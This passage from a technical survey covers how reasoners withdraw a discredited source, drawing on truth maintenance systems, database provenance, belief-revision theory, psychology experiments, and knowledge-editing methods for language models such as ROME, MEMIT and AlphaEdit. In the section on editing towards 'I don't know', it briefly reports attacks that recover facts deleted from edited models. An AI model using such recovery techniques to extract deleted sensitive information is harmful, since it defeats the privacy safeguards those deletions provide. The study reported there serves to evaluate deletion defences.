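De Kleer's system can also remove a justification directly, but it must then recompute the labels of everything that followed from it. If the justification had contributed to a nogood, the system may also have to restore more specific nogoods that it had discarded as redundant, and restoring them can affect any label. De Kleer calls direct removal a bad idea and recommends declaring the relevant assumption contradictory instead.

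For a retracted trial, this would mean recording {R} as a nogood, and the system would delete every environment containing R from its labels. But an inquiry might later clear R, and de Kleer warns that removing a nogood can take an enormous amount of work. Ignoring the environments that contain R is safer when a retraction might be reversed.

### The same problem in databases

A database that stores query results, called views, has to update them when someone deletes a record. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) gives two algorithms for updating a view without recomputing all of it.

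One method counts the derivations of each result. Treat R and Q as records in a database and the three claims as results. Claim a has one derivation and b has two. Claim c also has two, since a can combine with either derivation of b. Deleting R leaves a and c with no derivations and b with one, so only b remains. Counting fails when results can depend on themselves, as with a and v.

For those cases, Gupta and colleagues developed Delete/Rederive, whose two phases match those of relabelling. In this example, it first deletes a, b and c, then restores b, which still follows from Q. If R returns, someone has to insert its record again, and the database has to derive a and c afresh because it stores no justifications.

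Another approach is to store a formula with each result showing how it was derived. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, give each original record its own variable. They multiply variables when a derivation uses records together and add them when there are alternative derivations. The results are ordinary polynomials. For the drug example, writing each record's name for its variable:

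- a = R
- b = R + Q
- c = a × b = R(R + Q) = R² + RQ

The two terms of c stand for its two derivations. The derivation R² uses the trial twice, once to show that the drug works and once to show that it is safe. The derivation RQ takes the safety claim from the registry instead.

The reasoner withdraws the trial by setting R to zero. Then a = 0, b = Q and c = 0, so a and c are lost and b remains. Each product in a polynomial represents a derivation and is zero if any factor is zero, so every derivation that used the withdrawn record is lost. A result is a sum of these products, which is zero only if every term is, so the result is lost only if all its derivations are. The polynomials do not change, so the reasoner can restore the trial by giving R its old value.

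An older method, why-provenance, recorded only the set of records that contributed to each result. For both b and c this set is {R, Q}, although b survives the retraction and c does not. Green and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with two query results whose polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. Both results used records r and s, but if r proves untrustworthy, the first polynomial becomes zero and the second becomes 2s². To work out how a retraction affects a conclusion, a list of its sources therefore has to show which were needed together and which were alternatives.

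The polynomials contain all the information in the other methods. Setting every variable to 1 gives the number of derivations, which is 2 for both b and c. The variables can also be treated as true or false, with addition as "or" and multiplication as "and". R² + RQ then becomes "R, or both R and Q", which simplifies to R, de Kleer's label for c.

They can also express degrees of support, which IN and OUT cannot. Suppose the trial is sound with probability 0.6 and the registry with probability 0.5, independently of each other. Green and colleagues interpret each variable as an event, combine the events with "and" and "or", and only then calculate a probability. Claim c has sound support exactly when the trial, R, is sound, so the answer is 0.6. Putting the numbers straight into the polynomial for c would give 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66, which is wrong because it treats the two uses of the trial as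 separate events and counts some cases twice. For b, the answer is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The answers for c and b are the probabilities that the claims have sound support, and the claims could be true without it.

Circular rules require infinite sums. If a follows from R or from v, and v follows from a, then a has infinitely many derivations, because a derivation can start from R and pass through v any number of times. Green and colleagues extend the method to such cases using number systems that include infinity. Every derivation of a or v still begins with R, and they define infinity times zero as zero, so setting R to zero removes both claims.

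The polynomials have no subtraction, and the method covers only queries that combine records, select from them or offer alternatives. It does not cover conclusions drawn from the absence of a record, such as the conclusion that a drug is untested because the database contains no trial of it. The method therefore cannot handle justifications with a non-empty OUT-list.

Green and colleagues developed the polynomials for ORCHESTRA, a system in which separate organisations share data, trust one another's records to different degrees, and sometimes delete records others have used. The polynomial for the conclusion with 20 premises would have the same 1,048,576 terms as its label if written out in full, but it can be factored into a product of 20 short sums. ORCHESTRA stores derivations as a graph, much like a network of justifications, and Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management*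 puts the overhead at about 30%.

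## Revising beliefs when the reasons were not kept

Truth maintenance systems can withdraw a source because they record how they derived each conclusion. People rarely keep such records, and some philosophers have argued that they shouldn't try. A neural network's weights don't hold such records either, so whether these philosophers are right affects what we can reasonably expect of a network when a source is discredited.

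Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, compares the foundations and coherence theories of belief revision. In the foundations theory, a reasoner should hold a derived conclusion only while it has at least one noncircular argument for it from more basic beliefs. In the coherence theory, a reasoner should keep a belief as long as it fits with the others, regardless of how it was formed, and should change as little as possible when something has to change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* describes this as a difference in the burden of proof, since a foundations theorist needs a reason to keep a belief and a coherence theorist needs a reason to give it up.

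### Karen's aptitude test

The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986), using the example of a student called Karen. She reads in an aptitude report that she has a talent for science and music but little for history or philosophy. The report fits her good grades in physics and poor grades in philosophy, but she has also done well in history and badly in music. She concludes that the history course must have been easy and that she didn't work hard enough at music. Some days later, she learns that the report was about someone else and that her own results are lost.

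On the foundations theory, Karen should give up everything that rested on the report, including her new explanations of her grades. On the coherence theory, she must stop believing that the report was hers, but she may keep the rest. Her belief that she lacks talent for history still fits with her belief that the course was easy, and nothing she has learned suggests that she is good at history. These two beliefs now support each other, as claims a (the drug lowers blood pressure) and v (it relaxes blood vessels) did after trial report R was retracted, and a truth maintenance system would remove both.

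Most people would probably side with the foundations theory here. Harman's main objection was that nobody could follow it in general. *Harman's Hardness Arguments* (Millgram, 1991) quotes him arguing that people would have to clutter their minds with huge numbers of original observations and intermediate steps. If Karen has forgotten that her opinion of the history course began with the report, she cannot know that she should give it up.

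Harman did accept a weaker rule, that people should stop believing something when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. So if Karen remembers that only the report made her think she was musical, she should drop that belief. The two theories disagree mainly about what she should do if she has forgotten.

Millgram replied that people find it hard to remember their reasons, but computers can easily store what supported each inference. Computing coherence may be harder. Harman never defined coherence exactly, but one plausible measure is how reliably beliefs support each other through all the paths that connect them. No efficient method is known for calculating this in an arbitrary network. A reasoner also cannot safely improve coherence one small change at a time, because a change that helps locally may reduce the coherence of the whole.

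David Christensen raised a different objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Suppose someone flips a coin and, without looking at it, decides to believe that it landed tails. This person has no reason to stop believing it, but the belief is plainly unjustified. By contrast, someone who has forgotten where they learned that India has more people than the United States may reasonably go on believing it. Christensen attributes the difference to the second person's other beliefs, such as that they probably learned it from a reliable source and that nobody has ever contradicted them.

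On this account, a forgotten source can still give a claim some support if the reasoner has grounds to think that its sources were generally good. That support disappears when the reasoner learns that the claim came from a bad source.

### What people do when their evidence is discredited

Psychologists have tested whether people give up beliefs in this situation. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) asked participants to pick out the genuine suicide note from each of 25 pairs. The experimenters told participants that they had got 24, 17 or 10 right, regardless of their answers, and then explained that the scores were invented. Participants given high scores still rated their own performance and ability more highly than participants given low scores rated theirs, although all of them should have gone back to whatever they thought of their ability before the test.

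In a second experiment, observers who watched both the test and the explanation made the same mistake about the participants. A fuller explanation, which described how beliefs can persist after the evidence for them is gone, generally corrected the participants' views of themselves.

Harman took such experiments to show that people do not keep track of their reasons. But forgetting is not a very convincing explanation here, since the experimenters had just told the participants which evidence to ignore. Ross and colleagues suggested that people look for causes of their apparent success or failure. A participant with a high score might decide that she is good at reading people, and this belief could survive after she learns the score was false, like Karen's belief about the history course. She may have real evidence for it, but she looked for that evidence only because of the false score.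 With a low score, she might have found equally good evidence that she reads people badly.

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) found a similar effect with a news story. Participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire, one of which said a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later message said the closet had been empty. When asked questions such as what caused the explosions, many participants still mentioned the paint and gas, even though they could generally recall the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the messages pointed to another cause, such as arson.

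This correction was stronger than a withdrawal because it denied the original claim, but it still failed to remove the conclusions that participants had drawn from that claim. The arson result suggests that people find it easier to replace an explanation than to do without one. If so, showing that someone can replace a belief is weak evidence that they can withdraw it without a replacement.

### Contraction in the AGM theory

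The best-known formal theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a closed set of sentences, one that contains everything that follows logically from its members. No real person believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the set as what a person is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

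Contracting a set of beliefs K by a claim p produces a smaller set, written K ÷ p, that no longer implies p. The reasoner should give up as little as possible, but there is often more than one way to do this. Someone who believes a, b and "if a and b, then c" can stop believing c by giving up any one of the three. In this theory, the reasoner chooses between such options using epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly the reasoner would give them up. A law of nature would usually rank above a single observation because it explains more.

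An ordering like this could help a truth maintenance system select which assumption to retract when it finds a contradiction. But Shapiro found in 1998 that researchers in the two traditions almost never cited each other.

The most disputed part of the theory is the recovery postulate:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Under this postulate, a reasoner who gives up p and then adds it back regains every original belief. The postulate follows from the aim of losing as little as possible. If K contains a belief q, it also contains "if p, then q", because that follows from q. The reasoner can keep this conditional when giving up p, because keeping it can never bring p back. When p returns, it combines with the conditional to give q again.

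The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the recovery postulate. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore that he is a criminal. New information leads them to give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. They then learn that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal. Under the postulate, they must again believe that he is a mass murderer.

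The same thing can happen with R's claim that the drug lowers blood pressure within a week. If the reasoner gives up a after the retraction, and a new trial then supports a without measuring how quickly the drug works, the recovery postulate requires the reasoner to believe the "within a week" claim again too.

Logicians have not found a good way to avoid this while keeping closed sets. One attempt, severe withdrawal, drops the recovery postulate but links unrelated beliefs. For any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other. In the encyclopedia's example, a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief without losing the other, but under severe withdrawal she can do this for at most one of them.

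### Separating basic beliefs from derived ones

Closed sets also don't distinguish basic beliefs from derived ones. In the drug example, the reasoner derived c (doctors should prescribe the drug) from a and b. But since the closed set contains a, it also contains "if c, then a", and a follows from that and c. The set therefore doesn't show whether the reasoner derived c from a or a from c.

A belief base avoids this by listing only the beliefs that the reasoner holds in their own right. Everything else follows from the list, and disappears when the list no longer implies it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson did much to develop this approach. Consider two doctors, one of whom worked out c from the trial while the other accepted c as a separate belief, perhaps on the advice of an expert panel with its own evidence:

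| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Belief base | a; b; "if a and b, then c" | a; b; c |
| Closed set | everything that follows | exactly the same set |
| Base after removing a | b; "if a and b, then c" | b; c |
| Does c survive? | no | yes |

The doctors' closed sets are identical because each base implies everything in the other. Only the bases show that the doctors should respond differently to losing *a*.

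Belief bases also avoid the problem with recovery. If "lowers blood pressure within a week" is in the base and "lowers blood pressure" is only derived from it, removing the general claim means deleting the specific one. Adding the general claim back doesn't restore the specific one.

A base that lists only medical claims still doesn't record their sources, so if b is in the base, we can't tell whether it rests on R, on the registry Q, or on both. The base can instead contain "R is sound", "Q is sound", and conditionals such as "if R is sound, then a". Removing "R is sound" then has the same result as in a truth maintenance system, with the conditionals serving as justifications.

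*Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) argues that even coherence theorists need the distinction between basic and derived beliefs. It proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing beliefs as a logically closed set, and suggests that justification depends on how well the basic beliefs cohere.

### Is it worth keeping track of reasons?

Gärdenfors (1992), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, gives a faulty measuring instrument as an example of when contraction is needed. That is a case of withdrawing a source, yet Gärdenfors preferred a theory that does not record sources. One reason, given in a passage that Doyle quotes, was that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". Gärdenfors argued that justifications rarely fail, so most beliefs would remain justified even if nobody kept a record, and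 agreed with Harman that the foundations theory does not describe how people think.

A further argument was that an entrenchment ordering can already contain the information about reasons. Suppose Oscar is wearing his hat and it is raining. If the reasoner gives up the belief that it is raining, should it still believe that Oscar is wearing his hat? The answer depends on which of two conditionals is more entrenched:

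- "If Oscar is wearing his hat, it is raining"
- "If it is not raining, Oscar is wearing his hat"

Suppose we withdraw the belief that it is raining. If rain is Oscar's only reason to wear a hat, "Oscar wears a hat only if it rains" is more entrenched than "Oscar wears a hat even if it does not rain", and we also give up the belief that he is wearing one. If he wears a hat in all weathers, the second conditional is more entrenched and we keep the belief. Likewise, when we withdraw the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure, we also give up the claim that doctors should prescribe it if "doctors should prescribe the drug only if it lowers blood pressure" is more entrenched than "doctors should prescribe it even if it does not".

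Doyle replied that a useful program doesn't have to think as people do, and that people might prefer one that reasons better than they can. A program that stores a reason doesn't have to act on it every time. A truth maintenance system can even imitate the coherence theory by giving every belief an extra justification that is valid unless someone directly challenges the belief.

Doyle also disputed the argument about computational effort. Relabelling is fast when all the justifications are monotonic. By contrast, a standard way of storing an entrenchment ordering can take exponentially more space than the belief base, so even reading it could take exponential time. The ordering must also change whenever the reasoner learns a new reason. Doyle argued that if the ordering captures everything in the reasons, updating it should take about as much work as keeping the reasons.

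A more specific problem with recovering reasons from the ordering is that it can miss them when a belief has more than one source. The definition that Gärdenfors discussed counts one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. But b, the belief that the drug is safe, has two independent sources, the trial and the registry. Giving up either leaves b in place, so by this definition neither is a reason for b. Gärdenfors acknowledged another flaw, that the definition allows beliefs to be reasons for each other in a circle, and hoped that someone would find a better definition.

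Doyle's case seems stronger for computers. Retractions may be rare, but their effects can spread widely, and ORCHESTRA showed that a database can store derivations with modest overhead. Gärdenfors's argument is more persuasive for people, who can't enlarge their memories.

*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved the two theories equivalent, settling a question that Gärdenfors and Doyle had left open. Even so, a reasoner can drop a and c but keep b only if it has stored either its reasons or a suitable ordering.

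### What would count as success without records

If a system keeps no reasons, a foundations theorist can judge it by its behaviour. After R is retracted, the system should answer as if it had never read R, even if it can't explain why. A coherence theorist would ask whether the system's remaining beliefs fit together and whether it changed more than it had to. Hansson's *Coherentist Contraction* requires at minimum that a coherent set of beliefs still be coherent after contraction. For example, someone who stops believing that he posted a letter to a colleague abroad should also stop believing that the colleague has read it, unless the letter could have arrived some other way.

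How far the two standards differ depends on what the system learns about R:

| New information | Foundations theory | Coherence theory |
|---|---|---|
| The journal has retracted R, but the system cannot connect R with a | drop a and c, keep b | may keep all three |
| The journal has retracted R, and R was the only evidence for a | drop a and c, keep b | drop a, drop c if it no longer fits, keep b |
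| A sound new trial shows that the drug does not lower blood pressure | accept the new finding, drop c, keep b | the same |

In the first two cases, neither theory permits the system to conclude that the drug does not work. In the second case, a system that drops *a* but still recommends the drug fails the foundations standard. It also fails the coherence standard unless it has another reason to recommend the drug.

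The first case is where the theories really disagree. A system that keeps believing a might be ignoring the retraction, or it might have no way of knowing that a came from R. An experimenter can tell which is true by telling the system where a came from and asking again. If the system still believes a and has no other evidence for it, it fails by Harman's standard as well as Doyle's.

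## How one fact is edited in a network's weights

Suppose a language model still outputs the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure (claim a) after the only evidence for it, trial report R, has been retracted. Its developers could retrain it without R, but retraining a large model for every correction costs too much. Knowledge editing is cheaper and is meant to change one fact in a trained model while leaving everything else unchanged. Most current methods build on work from 2022 to 2024.

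An edit treats a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The editor takes this triple and a new object o*, such as Paris, and returns a model that should complete "The Space Needle is located in" with "Paris":

(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

For the drug, the edit might change (the drug, effect on blood pressure, lowers it) to (the drug, effect on blood pressure, none). Researchers usually check that the edited model gives the new object, still gives it when they reword the question, and answers questions about similar subjects as it did before.

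### Layers as key-value stores

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It relies on a view of how language models recall facts.

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and represents each piece as a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers update. In each layer, attention moves information between the pieces, and a feed-forward network processes each piece separately. The feed-forward network multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and then multiplies by a second matrix, W. ROME treats the vector that enters W as a key that identifies the subject, and the vector that comes out as a value that encodes information about that subject.

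Meng and colleagues supported this view with an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. They gave it 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the vectors for each prompt's subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original vectors one at a time. Restoring one in a middle layer, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring only a feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output.

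This is evidence that the middle feed-forward layers matter for recalling facts, but not that each fact has its own place there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found surprising differences between where such experiments locate a fact and where editing works. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) observed that the locating step tends to find areas related to the fact's subject rather than the whole fact.

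### The ROME update

ROME changes W in one layer. Let K be the keys that W already handles, V their values, k* the key for the edited subject, and v* the value that should now come out. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*

The constraint makes the edit, by requiring the subject's key to map exactly to the new value. The quantity to minimise is the total squared error on the existing keys, so among all the matrices that make the edit, ROME picks the one that disturbs the other keys least. The solution is

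Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The term v* − Wk* is the difference between the desired output and the current one. C summarises which directions the existing keys point in, and multiplying by its inverse steers the change towards directions in which those keys rarely point. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

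As a two-dimensional example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Suppose the text sample contains the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited subject has the key k* = (1, 1), and the edit requires v* = (1, 3).

1. The current output is (1, 1), so v* − Wk* = (0, 2).
2. C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1).
3. (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6).
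4. The added matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6), so Ŵ has the rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6).

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), common in the sample | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) |
| (0, 1), rare in the sample | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) |
| (4, −1), not in the sample | (4, −1) | (4, −1) |

The edit succeeds exactly, and the common key moves much less than the rare one. The squared error, with the common key counted four times, is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2. Moving both keys by 1 would also have made the edit, but with an error of 5.

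An edit changes the output for any other key k by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is zero for (4, −1), the key in the last row. The size of this change therefore depends on the angles between vectors, not on whether one fact follows from another.

Before applying the formula, ROME finds k* and v*. It gets k* by running the model on short texts that end with the subject and averaging the keys. It gets v* by searching for the vector that makes the model most likely to produce the new object, o*, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". This search is the only step that uses o* directly.

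Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts, so that the model could not have already learned the answers. After an edit, GPT-2 XL ranked the new object above the original in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it ranked the correct object above the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

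In one edit, Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine. The edited model then wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, which was neither true nor part of the edit. The researchers warned that edited models produce plausible new claims with no basis in evidence. Using a replacement edit to withdraw a discredited source can therefore add unsupported claims, when it should only remove them.

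### Editing many facts

Meng and colleagues meant ROME for studying how models store facts, and it edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which edits thousands together. MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a second squared error, to balance errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones, and spreads the change over several layers. After 10,000 edits to a model with 6 billion weights, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the same edits in sequence.

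*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects old facts more strictly. It allows only changes that have no effect on the keys for 100,000 Wikipedia triples. In the example above, protecting (1, 0) this way would allow only the second column of W to change. The edit would then leave (1, 0) exactly as it was but move (0, 1) to (0, 3).

After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the model preferred the new object in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's protection is less complete than the mathematics may suggest, since accuracy on similar subjects still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because Fang and colleagues treat small effects on them as zero. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the main results and found AlphaEdit stable up to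 3,000 edits, but its performance degraded after about 5,000 and its advantage was uneven on newer model families.

### Editing through the prompt

In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines it as placing an editing prompt that contains s, r and the new object before the user's question. The edit succeeds if the model then answers with the new object. The editing prompt often includes a few worked examples of using a supplied fact in place of one learned in training.

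To edit many facts, developers can store the new facts outside the model and retrieve the relevant one for each question. Deleting a stored fact undoes the edit, and the model again answers from its weights. Anyone who kept the matrix added by a ROME edit can subtract it to restore W. Neither step withdraws R, because R influenced the original weights through training, not through an edit.

As of 2026, retrieval seems to work better than editing weights. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a simple retrieval method did better than several kinds of weight editing in every condition they tested. They also found that weight edits consistently damaged the models' general abilities. Their explanation is that a model's internal vectors vary very little in some directions, so even a small edit can overwhelm the normal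 signal there.

In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) combine retrieval with training. They train a model once to reason step by step from whatever edited facts it receives, so later edits don't require changing the weights again.

Papers on newer weight-editing methods commonly use ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as baselines. *DOW-KE* (2026), for example, optimises the weights of several layers directly, and *DynEdit* (2026) is designed for long sequences of edits. Both kinds of weight editing require access to the weights, so outsiders can't use them on models that companies offer only as an online service.

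### What the objective leaves out

The ROME objective covers the edited fact and the facts to preserve, but it has no term for the edit's implications. The objectives of MEMIT and AlphaEdit also lack one.

Suppose a developer edits claim a to say that the drug has no effect on blood pressure. Claim c, that doctors should prescribe the drug, should then be withdrawn too. But c can enter the objective only as one of the facts to preserve. If the Wikipedia sample includes c's key, the method counts any change to c as an error. Otherwise, whether c changes depends on where its key lies relative to k*. The model may still answer correctly about c if it works out the answer from a each time someone asks, but the objective doesn't require it to.

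In a truth maintenance system, the stored justifications lead from R to a and from a to c, so the system can reach c without anyone naming it. A person using a weight editor has to work out that c should change but that b, the claim that the drug is safe at 10 mg, should not, and then write a separate edit for c.

The same fact stated in reverse order can require a second edit. Meng and colleagues note that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing one leaves the other unchanged.

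In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) formally defined the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that a model has to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. They used this definition to test editing methods, which mostly did poorly, but did not use it as an objective for a new method.

Some later methods try to include the edit's consequences. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes CaKE, which trains the model on generated multi-hop questions that use the new fact. The paper's own method finds the parts of the network that a multi-hop question activates and updates only those parts. Both methods still start from a new object, and both need someone to choose the questions.

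### Editing towards "I don't know"

A retraction poses a more basic problem for these methods, because it supplies no new object. ROME finds v* by making o* as likely as possible, so without an o* it has no target to optimize for. The notation allows an empty object, but as a starting point. Cohen and colleagues write (e, r, ∅) → (e, r, o*) for adding a fact that the model lacked, with e as the subject, and *MindBridge* (2025) uses the same form. A withdrawal would need the reverse, a change from an existing object to ∅.

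Reversing the arrow would still not be enough, because a triple does not record where a claim came from. Emptying the triple for b, for example, would remove a claim that the registry still supports.

Researchers have nevertheless adapted editing methods to remove facts. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) used ROME with two other objectives. One, called Fact Erasure, lowers the probability of the old answer, and the other trains the model to give an empty response. The researchers then tried to recover the deleted answers, allowing each attack 20 candidates. The attacks succeeded for 22–25% of facts after Fact Erasure and for 29–38% after the empty-response edit.

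Fact Erasure comes closest to contraction, since it involves no replacement answer. But it lowers the probability of the old answer as far as it can, rather than only to the level the remaining evidence supports.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, instead used "I don't know" as the new object. They edited 40 facts in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model and measured how much its answers overlapped with the original ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With AlphaEdit, the overlap was 0.08 for the edited facts and 0.69 for facts that the model should have kept. ROME also removed the edited facts, but it erased nearly all the others too, leaving an overlap of 0.04. ROME and MEMIT did much better when Li and colleagues merged several questions into one edit with a single refusal.

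This is still a replacement edit, with "I don't know" as the replacement. That answer may be right for claim a after the retraction, but the edit stores it as a response to a question and doesn't tie it to the lack of evidence. If an inquiry later clears R, a truth maintenance system would restore claim a automatically, but someone would have to edit the model again.

In *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can work out for themselves that an answer has become unknown. In one of their invented examples, the footballer Lionel Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan. Messi was Inter Miami's captain, so a model that learns only of the transfer should say that it doesn't know who the captain is now. The edit doesn't mention the captaincy, so the model has to infer from the transfer that its old answer no longer holds.

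Peng and colleagues gave the models each event in the prompt and did not test ROME or similar methods, which they considered unsuitable for edits that are not triples. GPT-4 answered 63.6% of the 797 "unknown" questions correctly, compared with 79.9% of the 1,374 questions that had a definite new answer. Five of the six models, all but GPT-3.5, did worse on the "unknown" questions. All six are now well behind the best models, so the scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The events also differ from retractions because they change the facts themselves, not only the evidence for them.

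## What ripple-effect benchmarks measure and find

Weight editors' objectives don't include a term for an edit's consequences, but an edited model might still work them out when asked. Several benchmarks test this by changing a fact and then asking questions whose answers depend on it. Most give the model a new fact without withdrawing one, so they test only indirectly how it would handle a retraction.

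### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits in 2023, covering six kinds of question. One of their examples falsely gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | now includes Carminowe's profession |
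| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | now includes Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | the same as before |

The first four criteria test whether the edit spreads far enough, and the last two whether it spreads too far.

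Cohen and colleagues generated the questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples:

1. They collected three sets of facts: recent additions to Wikidata, random facts, and facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages.
2. A recent fact served as the edit itself, since older models had not learned it. For the other two sets, they replaced the object with one from another triple with the same relation. France's capital could become London, for example, but not a person.
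3. For each of 54 relations, they listed by hand the other relations that depend on it, and wrote a rule for each. A new mother, for example, means new siblings, aunts and uncles. For the compositional questions, they followed Wikidata's links from the new object and to the edited subject.
4. They turned the resulting triples into text with handwritten templates.

This produced about 19 to 27 questions per edit. In a manual check of 200 questions, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical. The paper's abstract gives 5,000 edits, but its data section lists 4,000 (2,000 recent, 1,000 random and 1,000 popular). *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) pooled the three sets and had 4,686 edits.

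Before scoring a model, Cohen and colleagues removed any edit that had failed and any question that depended on facts the model did not already know. A model that doesn't know Carminowe's profession can't give it as the profession of Prince's sibling, even if the edit has spread well. But the filter also means that different models are scored on different questions. It kept 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2 and 94% of those about popular subjects for GPT-3. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the same filter to 100 edits and kept between 18 and 99 of them, depending on the condition. It warns against comparing the resulting scores without allowing for this difference.

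Liu and colleagues dropped the filter so that every method was tested on the same questions, but some failures then occur because the model never learned a related fact. For example, a model that has learned that Keir Starmer is prime minister, but not who his siblings are, will fail a question about the prime minister's siblings.

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. In-context editing, which put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", did better, beating ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion weights).

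Accuracy differed widely between the criteria included in the averages. It was at least 86.8% on subject aliasing in every setting, but this criterion only requires the model to recognise another name for the same subject. On logical generalization, which was much harder, ROME on GPT-J achieved 53.8% for random facts and only 5.5% for popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because they are connected to more facts. If so, the consequences of retracting a famous trial may be harder to get right than those of retracting an obscure one.

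### When "I don't know" counts as a failure

For three models, Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures each of ROME and in-context editing:

| Model and method | Gave the old answer | Gave no answer | Gave another wrong answer or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2, in-context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX, in-context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
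| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA, in-context | 11% | 71% | 18% |

"Gave no answer" covers outputs such as "unknown" or "a mystery". RippleEdits counts these as failures, which is reasonable when an edit replaces one fact with another, because the edit implies a definite new answer. But if trial report R were retracted and nobody else had tested the drug, "I don't know" would be the right answer to whether the drug lowers blood pressure (claim a), and RippleEdits would give a model no credit for it.

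Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect to include facts that the model should delete, but the answer to every test question in their benchmark is a fact that should be true after the edit. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether the model has dropped a fact without replacing it.

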